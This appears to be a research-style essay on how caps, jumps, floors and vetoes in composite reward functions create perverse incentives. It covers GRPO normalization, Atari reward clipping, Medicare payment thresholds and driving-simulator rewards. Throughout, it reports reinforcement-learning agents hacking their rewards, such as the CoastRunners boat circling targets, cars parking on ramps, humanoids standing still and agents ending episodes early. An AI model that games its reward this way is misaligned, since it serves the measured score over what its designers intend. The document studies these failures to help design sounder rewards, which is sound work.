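# Perverse incentives at caps, thresholds and jumps in composite reward functions

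## How caps, jumps and floors change what an optimizer does

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives its behaviour a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A policy is the rule the trained system uses to choose its actions or, if it is a language model, to write its answers. Most rewards used in practice measure more than one thing. For example, someone training a delivery robot may score speed and battery use separately, then combine the scores with a sum, a product or rules that switch between them. The combined score is a composite reward, and the separate scores are its terms.

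Designers usually modify the terms of a composite reward. They may cap one term so that it cannot outweigh the others, add a bonus when another reaches a target, or cancel all credit if the answer breaks a rule. Each choice is sensible on its own, but these choices create points where the relation between behaviour and reward changes abruptly. Near such a point, the highest-scoring behaviour may be one the designer did not intend.

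### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the designer wanted. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

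*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. Each policy π has a value J(π), its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. A designer may train on a proxy instead of the reward they care about, the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises J under the proxy and lowers J under the true reward.

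Their example is a cleaning robot with a composite reward that sums over three rooms. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher under the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen, 2 to 1, although its true worth is lower, 2.5 to 3. If the kitchen were really worth 2, the proxy would rank these two options correctly. Erasing a distinction between outcomes, as a cap does, can therefore be harmless or harmful depending on the numbers.

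Skalse and colleagues also proved that when policies can choose actions at random, any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. Practically every boundary is hackable by that standard, so it is more useful to ask how much harm a given boundary does and whether training will find the exploit.

A stronger optimizer may exploit a boundary that causes no trouble with a weaker one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some model size. One reward, for cars merging onto a highway, was based on average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small models merged their car into the traffic,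 but large ones parked it on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because a merging car slows down the many cars already on the road.

### The kinds of boundary

In the formulas below, x is the quantity a term measures, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Boundary | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | min(x, c) | Above c, more of the thing earns nothing |
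| Floor | max(x, f) | Below f, further harm costs nothing |
| Kink | s₁·x up to k, then s₁·k + s₂·(x − k) | The slope changes from s₁ to s₂ at k, with no break in level |
| Jump | g(x) + J·1[x ≥ m] | A tiny step across m changes the reward by J |
| Threshold bonus | B·1[x ≥ m] | A fixed reward B, paid once x reaches m |
| Veto | r if v ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Failing the test on v cancels the credit r |

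Caps and floors are both kinks in the reward. The slope drops to zero at a cap, while at a floor it is zero until x rises above f. Threshold bonuses and vetoes both produce jumps. The size of a bonus is fixed in advance, but a veto removes whatever the rest of the answer was worth, so an answer that is otherwise better loses more when vetoed.

The veto formula comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on training language models with several rewards at once. *GDPO* recommends it for cases where one objective is much easier than another, because the model then often concentrates on the easy one whatever weights the designer sets. Under the formula, the model earns the reward for the easy objective only once the hard one reaches a threshold, so it can't earn that reward by pursuing the easy objective alone.

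### Four effects in small numbers

**A cap moves effort to other terms.** Suppose a policy has ten units of effort to divide between a and b, and the reward is 2·min(a, 4) + b. The designer values a at two points per unit with no upper limit, and added the cap only to keep the numbers tidy.

| Split of effort | Capped reward | Value without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 | 8 | 20 |
| a = 4, b = 6 | 14 | 14 |
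| a = 0, b = 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a policy splits ten units of effort between a and b. Each unit of a is worth two points to the designer and each unit of b is worth one, but the reward stops counting a at 4. Up to that cap, moving a unit of effort from b to a gains two points of reward and loses one. Past it, the same move gains nothing and still loses one. The policy therefore does best with four units of a and six of b, which gives the designer 14 points of value when 20 were available. Raising the weight on a doesn't help, because the best split is the same even at five points a unit. To get more of a, the designer has to raise or remove the cap. The cap is appropriate if the designer has no use for a fifth unit of a. It becomes a problem when the fifth unit still matters, or when b is something like word count that a policy can increase without helping anyone.

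**A jump in the reward attracts policies that would otherwise stop just short of it.** Suppose a policy earns a bonus of 3 once x reaches 10, and each unit of x past its usual stopping point lowers the rest of its reward by 1. A policy that would have stopped at 8 gains 3 and loses 2 by moving to 10, so it moves. One that would have stopped at 7.1 also moves, for a net gain of only 0.1. One that would have stopped at 6 stays there, because moving would lose 4 to gain 3. Policies that would have stopped between 7 and 10 therefore all end up at 10. Those already past 10 collect the bonus without changing what they do.

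A bonus for crossing a threshold gives an optimizer a reason to raise the measure from as far below the threshold as the bonus divided by the points lost per unit of increase. If padding an answer raises the measure and loses only half a point per unit, a three-point bonus encourages padding from up to six units below, and the optimizer can earn the bonus by padding.

**A jump can also change how much risk an optimizer takes.** Suppose an optimizer earns one point of reward per point scored, plus a bonus of 5 for reaching 10 points. A safe option always scores 9, while a gamble scores 6 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 8. The bonus raises the gamble's expected reward to ½·6 + ½·(10 + 5) = 10.5, which is more than the safe option's 9. Any bonus above 2 makes the gamble the better choice.

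The effect reverses on the other side of the mark. A sure 10 now scores 15 with the bonus. A gamble between 8 and 14 has a higher average before the bonus, 11 points, but scores only ½·8 + ½·19 = 13.5 because it misses the bonus half the time. Skalse and colleagues give an example that runs in this direction, with a smooth true reward and a step-shaped proxy. An even chance of moving to either of two neighbouring states scores higher than staying put under the true reward, but lower under the proxy. The same bonus can therefore make a policy take too much risk just below the mark and too little just above it.

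**A floor removes the penalty for further harm.** Suppose a policy gains 0.2 points of speed for every unit of damage d it causes, and the damage term is max(−d, −5). The total falls from 0 with no damage to −5 + 1 = −4 at five units. Each further unit adds 0.2 and subtracts nothing, so the total is back to 0 at 25 units and reaches +1 at 30, which is better than doing no harm. Without the floor, 30 units of damage would have scored −24.

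The penalty in this example discourages small harms but still lets large ones increase the total reward. It also stops discouraging further harm once a policy has hit the floor through bad luck, since nothing the policy does can make the term worse. Floors also reward gambling. With a floor at 0, an even chance of +4 or −20 counts as 2 points on average and beats a certain 1, although its true average is −8.

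### How economists measure the response

Economists have long studied these shapes, mostly in tax schedules, and have a method for detecting how people respond to them. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, divides the boundaries into kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and notches, where the level jumps. Bunching is an excess of outcomes just on the favorable side of a boundary, with few just short of it. To measure it, a researcher plots how many people report each income, fits a smooth curve to the data well away from the boundary, extends the curve through the boundary, and counts the people in excess of the curve there.

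Kinks have only a weak effect on behavior. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined US tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He found some bunching where the first income tax bracket begins, and none at any other kink. The self-employed have more room to choose what income they report, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern.

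Jumps have a much stronger effect. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), Kleven and Waseem used the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Crossing into a higher bracket there raised the rate on all of a person's income. For example, if the rate rose from 5 to 7.5 percent at 100,000 rupees (made-up figures), someone earning 101,000 would keep 93,425, while someone earning exactly 100,000 would keep 95,000. Anyone earning between 100,000 and about 102,700 could work less and take home more. No one should be in that range, whatever their preferences, and Kleven and Waseem call it a region of strictly dominated choice.

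The study found sharp bunching below the cutoffs and fewer people than expected above them. Many people nevertheless remained in the dominated regions, where about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed did not respond. The study attributes this largely to ignorance of the rules and inattention. Without all the obstacles to responding, bunching among wage earners would have been ten times as large. A 2008 reform then let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead of jumps. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared, and there was no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks.

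Kleven and Waseem distinguish two kinds of kink, and the distinction carries over to rewards. People collect at a kink where the gain from going further falls, but they move away from a kink where the gain rises, which leaves few people near it. A cap is the first kind, which is why the best split in the first example was exactly at a = 4. A floor is the second kind, and in the damage example the worst point was right at the floor, at five units of damage.

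It is harder to judge how far the human numbers carry over to trained policies. People may fail to respond to a tax boundary because they don't know the rules. That doesn't apply to a policy, but a policy may never try the behaviour on the other side of a boundary, and then nothing in its training pushes it that way. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) also showed, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, that the amount of bunching does not reveal how responsive people are to tax rates unless one assumes something about how they differ to begin with. A large pile at the mark may mean a strong response, or it may mean that many people were close to the mark anyway. Comparing the same population with and without the boundary settles this. That comparison is often easy to make for a training run, since an engineer who suspects bunching in the logged scores can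 train again with the boundary removed.

### Discharge dates at long-term care hospitals

Records exist for American long-term care hospitals both with and without a jump in payment. These hospitals take patients who are still very ill after an ordinary hospital stay. Until October 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, paid them their estimated daily cost, about $1,071 a day, for as long as the patient stayed. The system that replaced it, fully in force from October 2007, paid about $1,380 a day up to a threshold day, another $13,625 when the patient reached that day (a jump), and nothing after that (a cap).

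*Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) compared discharges under the two systems. The threshold depended on the diagnosis and averaged 22.6 days. Under the new system, the share of stays ending on a given day rose from about 2 percent just before the threshold to 9 percent on the threshold day, and stayed high for about another week. Under the old daily payment, there was no spike on the corresponding day. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2018) independently found the same pattern, more often at for-profit hospitals.

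The worked example of a jump predicts a gap just below the threshold, yet discharges did not dip in the last days before it. Einav and colleagues explain this by the low cost of waiting. Before the threshold, the daily payment roughly covered the daily cost of care, so keeping a patient another day cost the hospital almost nothing, while a discharge permanently gave up the lump sum. The risk of losing the patient for some other reason was only about 2 percent a day. Keeping the patient was therefore worth nearly as much a week before the threshold as on the final day, so hospitals had no reason to change their behavior at the last moment. In the arithmetic above, the cost of a unit was close to zero, so the jump affected discharges through much of the stay, and looking only for a gap just below the threshold would have missed the effect.

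Medicare created this incentive unintentionally. It wanted to pay a lump sum per stay, as it did for ordinary hospitals, so that hospitals would not profit from prolonging stays. Officials then worried that hospitals would take the lump sum and send patients away after a few days, so they kept daily payment for short stays. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they made payment jump at the threshold where one replaced the other. Einav and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of stays under the old system would have been shorter than the threshold, which puts the jump near the middle of the distribution.

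The study found no convincing effect on deaths. With 95 percent confidence, it ruled out an increase in 90-day mortality of more than 1.8 percent of its usual level from an extra day in the hospital. The patients whose discharge date shifted because of the jump were among the healthier ones, and they could probably get similar care elsewhere. The jump did cost money. In the study's model of hospital behaviour, a schedule without it could cut Medicare's payments for the whole episode of care by 4.5 percent and still leave the hospitals with higher profits. Medicare changed the rule for fiscal year 2018. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017), short stays would earn a graduated daily rate, a change meant to remove the incentive to delay discharge.

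### What GRPO does to the size of a jump

Hospitals respond to dollars. A language model in training responds to the reward only after the training method has rescaled it, and the most common rescaling has a large effect at boundaries. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own training run, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The method then computes an advantage for every answer:

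advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token in an answer (roughly each word or piece of a word) more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The size of the advantage determines how much the probabilities change. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good the answer should have been, which saves compute.

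Suppose seven answers in a group of eight earn 1.0 and the eighth earns 0.9, perhaps because it just missed a threshold worth 0.1. The mean is 0.9875, so the eighth answer is 0.0875 below it. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of 0.0331 gives the answer an advantage of −2.65. If the eighth answer had failed completely and earned 0, the mean would be 0.875, the difference 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the advantage would still be −2.65.

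This is no accident of the numbers. If the odd answer trails the rest by a gap g, its distance from the mean is 7g/8 and the standard deviation is g·√7/8. The gap cancels, and −√7 is left. In a group of 64 a lone low scorer gets −√63, or about −7.9, again whatever the gap. (The exact figure depends on a convention. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the squared deviations by the size of the group, as here. Dividing by one less gives −2.47 for the group of eight, and the gap cancels just the same.)

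When the answers in a group differ only in whether they crossed a threshold, GRPO reinforces crossing it equally strongly whether the bonus is 0.1 or 10. In such groups, keeping a bonus small does not limit its influence, and making a penalty enormous does not add deterrence.

The size of a shortfall matters again when the group's rewards are more varied. With six answers at 1.0, one at 0.9 and one at 0, the advantages are about +0.42, +0.11 and −2.63. The answer at 0.9 now gets a small push upward, because the answer at 0 pulls the mean below 0.9. The same answer can therefore be strongly discouraged or mildly encouraged, depending on the other answers in the group.

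When every answer in a group has reached the cap on the main term, that term no longer distinguishes among them, and any difference in reward comes from the minor terms. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies even a tiny difference. If all eight answers are correct and one loses a hundredth of a point for length, that answer's advantage is −2.65, and a term the designer meant as a tie-breaker controls the whole update for that question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes more generally that when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is low and the advantages are high.

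Liu and colleagues show the same loss with groups of two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. Total rewards of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second group passed both tests. Some later methods subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which restores the proportions. In the group of eight, the near miss then gets −0.0875 and the disaster −0.875. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, the format score failed to converge in the version without the standard deviation, although that version did as well as their own method on correctness.

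The paper's own method, GDPO, normalizes each term separately and then adds the results, so the total preserves how many terms an answer satisfied, and passing two tests counts twice as much as passing one. Within each term, GDPO still divides by that term's standard deviation in the group. If seven answers tie and an eighth scores lower, the eighth gets −2.65 on that term whether it fell short slightly or by the full amount.

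## Clipped scores in Atari games

Engineers were rescaling rewards to keep training stable long before GRPO. The best-known case is *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). The paper describes training an agent called DQN (Deep Q-Network) on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The only information the agent received about each game was the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score.

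The team wanted to use the same network design and training settings for every game, but the games score on very different scales. During training, they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They tested the trained agents on the real scores. The paper acknowledges that this method prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one.

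### Why large scores upset training

DQN's network estimates, for each action, how much reward will follow. After each move, training compares the estimate with a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

The discount factor γ, usually 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Training then changes the network's weights to shrink the gap between its estimate and the target. A bigger gap produces a bigger change, and a setting called the step size scales all the changes. A step size that suits a game that awards one point at a time is far too large for a game that awards a thousand.

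*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that in every layer of the network below the last, updates grow with the square of the targets' size. Doubling all the scores in a game quadruples those updates, and a large enough update can erase what the network has already learned.

They also measured the typical size of the update signal (the gradient) on 57 Atari games. With the real scores, it varied across games by a factor of more than a million, even after leaving out the most extreme 5 percent of games. Clipping reduced that factor to a little under ten thousand. The range remained wide because clipping equalizes the size of rewards but not how often they arrive.

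### Pellets and ghosts

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets worth 10 points each and normally loses a life by touching a ghost. Eating a power pellet turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them for extra points (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Each ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 points, according to DeepMind's *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018).

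After clipping, eating a pellet and eating a ghost each give a reward of 1. The cap applies to each scoring event, not to the total for the game, so the agent can still increase its reward by scoring more often, but it gains nothing extra from events worth more points.

Suppose the agent has just eaten a power pellet and a blue ghost is a short way off its route. Catching the ghost takes as long as eating three pellets.

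| Choice | Points in the game | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the route and eat three pellets | 30 | 3 |
| Catch a 200-point ghost | 200 | 1 |
| Catch a 1,600-point ghost | 1,600 | 1 |

In the game's scoring, the lowest-scoring ghost is worth 20 pellets and the highest-scoring one is worth 160. With clipped rewards, no ghost is worth more than one pellet. Giving up three pellets to eat the lowest-scoring ghost therefore gains 170 points in the game but lowers the training reward by 2.

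The detour for the ghost lowers the agent's discounted return even though the three pellets stay in the maze and can be eaten later, because it delays every later pellet too. If the agent eats a pellet every five moves and γ is 0.99, a detour of fifteen moves reduces the discounted value of the pellets by about 2.9 clipped points, while the ghost at the end adds about 0.9. The pellets don't run out, because clearing a maze starts a new level.

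The behaviour matched. Van Hasselt and Hessel report that agents with clipped rewards ate only pellets and never bothered to chase ghosts.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a simplified version of Bowling in which each game is a single throw. With clipped rewards, a strike earns no more than knocking down one pin, so any policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every point is already worth 1 or −1.

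### How Pop-Art removes the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed leaving the rewards unclipped and normalizing the learning targets. Their method, Pop-Art, does three things each time a new target Y arrives.

1. **It updates the running statistics.** Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ of the targets and a running mean ν of their squares. Each moves a small fraction β of the way toward the new value, so μ becomes (1 − β)μ + βY and ν becomes (1 − β)ν + βY². The current spread is σ = √(ν − μ²).
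2. **It corrects the output layer.** The network produces a normalized number n, and the actual prediction is σn + μ. Changing μ and σ would therefore change every prediction the network makes, including the good ones. To prevent this, Pop-Art replaces the last layer's weights w with (σ/σ′)w and its offset b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where the primes mark the new statistics.
3. **It trains on the normalized target.** The network takes an ordinary learning step toward (Y − μ′)/σ′.

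For example, if μ is 20, σ is 10 and the network outputs 1.5 for some position, it predicts 10 × 1.5 + 20 = 35 points. The agent then eats its first few ghosts, and the statistics change to μ′ = 50 and σ′ = 60. Without the correction, the network would now predict 140 points for the same position. The correction changes the output to −0.25, which keeps the prediction at 60 × (−0.25) + 50 = 35 points.

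Van Hasselt and colleagues showed the effect of the second step, the correction, in a small test. They trained a network to read binary numbers up to 1,023 and included the number 65,535 once every thousand examples. With normalization but no correction, the network learned faster than it did without normalization, but its errors on the ordinary numbers jumped after each outlier. The correction prevented these jumps and let the network adapt its normalization statistics much faster.

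Pop-Art updates its normalization statistics before it updates the network, so an unexpectedly huge target increases the scale before the network trains on it. As a result, the magnitude of a normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.0001. This bound gives some of the protection of clipping without setting a limit in game points.

GRPO distorted rewards by dividing them by a different standard deviation for each question. Pop-Art applies a single scale to the whole game at any moment, so a 200-point ghost is still worth 20 pellets.

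### What changed on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art with Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating future rewards. They trained it on each of the 57 games for 200 million frames, once with the usual clipping and once with Pop-Art and unclipped scores. They then had the best agent for each game play 100 times, for up to 30 minutes each time.

Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. With scores scaled by human and random play, the median difference was +0.4 percent and the mean was +34 percent. Scores barely changed on the typical game, but rose or fell a lot on some others.

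| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,412 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

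These scores are from 2016, and later agents have far surpassed many of them, but the two columns on the right are still worth comparing. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose by more than 80 percent.

In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher in the long run. The agent trained on the real scores learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents optimize only roughly the next dozen seconds. The unclipped agent was pursuing the right points over too short a horizon, and clipping happened to compensate.

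Star Gunner looks like a different kind of failure. The Pop-Art agent scored less than random play there, as it did in Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. An agent that had found a short-sighted strategy would normally still beat random play, so the Pop-Art agent probably failed to learn much in these games.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) describes a problem with Pop-Art in games where rewards grow as play goes on. In Video Pinball, for example, the player builds up a bonus multiplier until losing a life. Once an agent reaches the large rewards, Pop-Art divides everything by a large scale factor σ, and the small early rewards almost vanish from the training signal. But the agent still needs the skills that earn those early rewards to reach the large ones.

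They demonstrated the problem with a game they built, Ponglantis. It starts as Pong, and after the player scores 10 points it switches to Atlantis, where rewards are roughly 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress past the Pong stage, although agents of this kind normally play Pong well. A clipped agent is less exposed to this problem because its rewards are capped at 1.

### The case for clipping

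Pop-Art's mixed results are one argument for clipping, but the results of an agent with neither Pop-Art nor clipping are a stronger one. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single network to play all 57 games. Differences in scale are especially damaging in this setup because high-scoring games can dominate the updates. The scores below are medians across games, with 0 representing random play and 100 a human player.

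| Agent | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, the standard agent | 59.7 | 0.3 |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7 | 107.0 |

Without the clip, the standard agent learned nothing on at least half the games. Deleting the clip to fix the ghost problem would have left a designer with an agent that hardly plays Ms. Pac-Man at all, instead of one that plays it badly. Pop-Art recovered nearly all of the performance lost by removing the clip, though the clipped version still had a slightly higher median score.

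Clipping also helps PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard training algorithm that works differently from DQN. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), Sullivan, Huang and colleagues call clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat." They ran PPO with and without it on the 57 games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. PPO did much worse without clipping. Adding five stabilizing techniques from DreamerV3, a newer agent, recovered most of the loss but still left PPO slightly behind the clipped version.

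Both comparisons rely on medians across games, which can be high even if an agent ignores every ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. They are good evidence that clipping stabilizes training but weak evidence that it preserves the right behaviour. Clipping works well on Atari because in most of these games an agent that scores often also scores highly. Van Hasselt and colleagues make this point and warn that the heuristic doesn't carry over to other domains.

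### What agents do now

Most agents that learn from real scores now compress large numbers smoothly instead of cutting them off. Pohlen and colleagues introduced one version, which applies this function to the network's predictions:

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The compression function turns 10 points into 2.4, 200 into 15.2 and 1,600 into 55.0. If a designer applied it to the rewards themselves, a 200-point ghost would be worth only about six pellets. Pohlen and colleagues avoid this by undoing the compression before they add each new reward, so the sums are in real points and only the stored predictions are compressed. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged in games without randomness.

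When outcomes are random, the method can favour safe options. Suppose one action leads to 150 points for certain and another to either 0 or 400 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, 200 to 150, but the network learns the average of the compressed values, which is 11.5 for the gamble and 12.8 for the certain 150. Dann and Thangarajah nevertheless describe this kind of compression as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards by 2021, including in Agent57, then the strongest agent on the benchmark. Compression got further than Pop-Art on Ponglantis, but both failed on a version of Pong where the reward doubles with each point the player scores.

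DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, uses a logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

To predict rewards and returns, DreamerV3's network assigns probabilities to a row of fixed values, spaced closely near zero and more widely farther out. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of those values in ordinary points, which avoids the bias against gambles. DreamerV3 also divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that gap is larger than 1, so small differences stay small, whereas GRPO would magnify them. With these techniques, the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks. Not all of the techniques transfer to other algorithms, though. In the PPO tests, symlog gave most of the benefit, and the row of fixed values made results worse.

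*Horizon Imagination* (2026) uses symlog targets and the same limit on rescaling as DreamerV3. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips Atari rewards to −1, 0 and 1 in training and reports the real scores, as DQN did. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that researchers increasingly regard the Atari benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong agents from weak ones very well, and argues for using it to study how agents learn. He includes reward clipping among the choices that researchers should spell out, because an agent trained on clipped rewards is solving a different problem from the original game.

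## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

In most driving simulators, a collision subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward and ends the episode (one run of the task). The penalty is a jump in the reward, and ending the episode acts as a floor, because a car that has crashed can't lose any more points.

Suppose a car loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching its goal and loses 20 for crashing. A 50-step trip scores −50 + 10 = −40, while an immediate crash scores −20. Crashing immediately scores higher than completing any trip longer than 30 steps. It also scores higher than staying parked until a 100-step time limit, which scores −100. The step penalty is meant to discourage dawdling, but it can add up to more than the crash penalty, even though the crash penalty is twice the size of the goal reward.

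Adding 2 points to every step would remove the incentive to crash but create one to delay arriving. The 50-step trip would earn 60, but a car that drove in circles until the time limit would earn 100. Knox notes in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if all episodes are the same length. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the problem caused by negative step rewards termination bias and the one caused by positive step rewards survival bias.

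### Agents that quit early or stand still

Termination bias has been found in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent's reward is higher when its behaviour is harder to distinguish. Early in training the discriminator can do this easily, so in one common version of the reward nearly every step gives a negative reward. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), agents trained this way commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Another version of the reward is always positive, so the agent gains by staying in the episode however badly it imitates.

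Some walking simulations include an explicit survival bonus. A standard simulated humanoid earns 5 points for every timestep it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 timesteps earns about 5,000. Toppling forward at the end earns slightly more. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that its search method found policies that stood still for 1,000 timesteps. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only for the final scoring. They also objected to the scores that earlier papers had treated as success on this task, 2,500 and 5,280, because a humanoid that stands still exceeds the first and comes close to the second.

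Removing the bonus doesn't suit every method. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker with a different training algorithm and found that 1 worked far better than the others. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

The end of an episode can distort behaviour even when the agent cannot control when it comes. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward for being at a target when time ran out, and received small penalties before then that were larger while it walked. Discounting favoured delaying those penalties, so the policy learned to wait and then sprint at the last moment. The designers also had to guard against policies that jumped or leaned at the target just before the end. In simulation the episode stops before the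 robot lands, but a real robot would crash.

### Nineteen papers on driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this kind of error in published work. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the team got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers.

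Their ordering test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward should give it the higher total. The test could be applied to only nine of the 10 rewards, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulator. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

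One of the seven came from a racing video game and had no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by road safety standards. The table shows the other six. The last two columns are the audit's estimates, and the middle column gives the driving time needed to earn back the collision penalty at the speeds the audit assumed. Each paper uses its own scale, so the totals are comparable only within a row.

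| Reward | Collision penalty | Driving that earns it back | Crash halfway | Left parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 0.00002 | about 1 microsecond | 501 | 0 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 100 | 0.17 seconds | 16,900 | 0 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 0.2 seconds | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 0.33 seconds | 673.9 | 0 |
| City routes with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 6.7 seconds | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
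| End-to-end city driving, 2020 | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 599 | 25 |

In five of the six rows, the cause is that the car earns points continuously for speed or progress but loses points for a collision only once. CARLA's reward gives 1 point per metre of progress. Under the audit's interpretation, destroying the car completely deducts 0.00002 points, which the car would earn by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

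The fifth row is closer to the example at the start of this section. Its reward function subtracts 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a collision, and also penalizes a parked car every second for being below its target speed. Crashing at once would lose about 50 points, while staying parked until the six-minute limit would lose more than 3,700.

The totals depend on the assumed speed and trip length (usually 1 km), but which outcome scores higher mostly doesn't. Under CIRL's reward, for example, even with an extra 1,000-point penalty for straying into the oncoming lane, the car would score less than a parked car only if it crashed within about two seconds of reaching 60 km/h.

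If a reward fails the test, a policy that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that stays parked, so no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice. A trained car won't necessarily crash on purpose, because all nine rewards score a completed trip above a crash, and a policy that can drive well therefore scores higher by doing so. A car that crashes also loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the trip, which can be a strong deterrent. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agent learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, provided that no reward followed a collision.

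### How many kilometres per collision?

A reward can pass the ordering test and still give a policy that crashes often a higher score than staying parked. In Knox's example from the lecture slides, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The order is right, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

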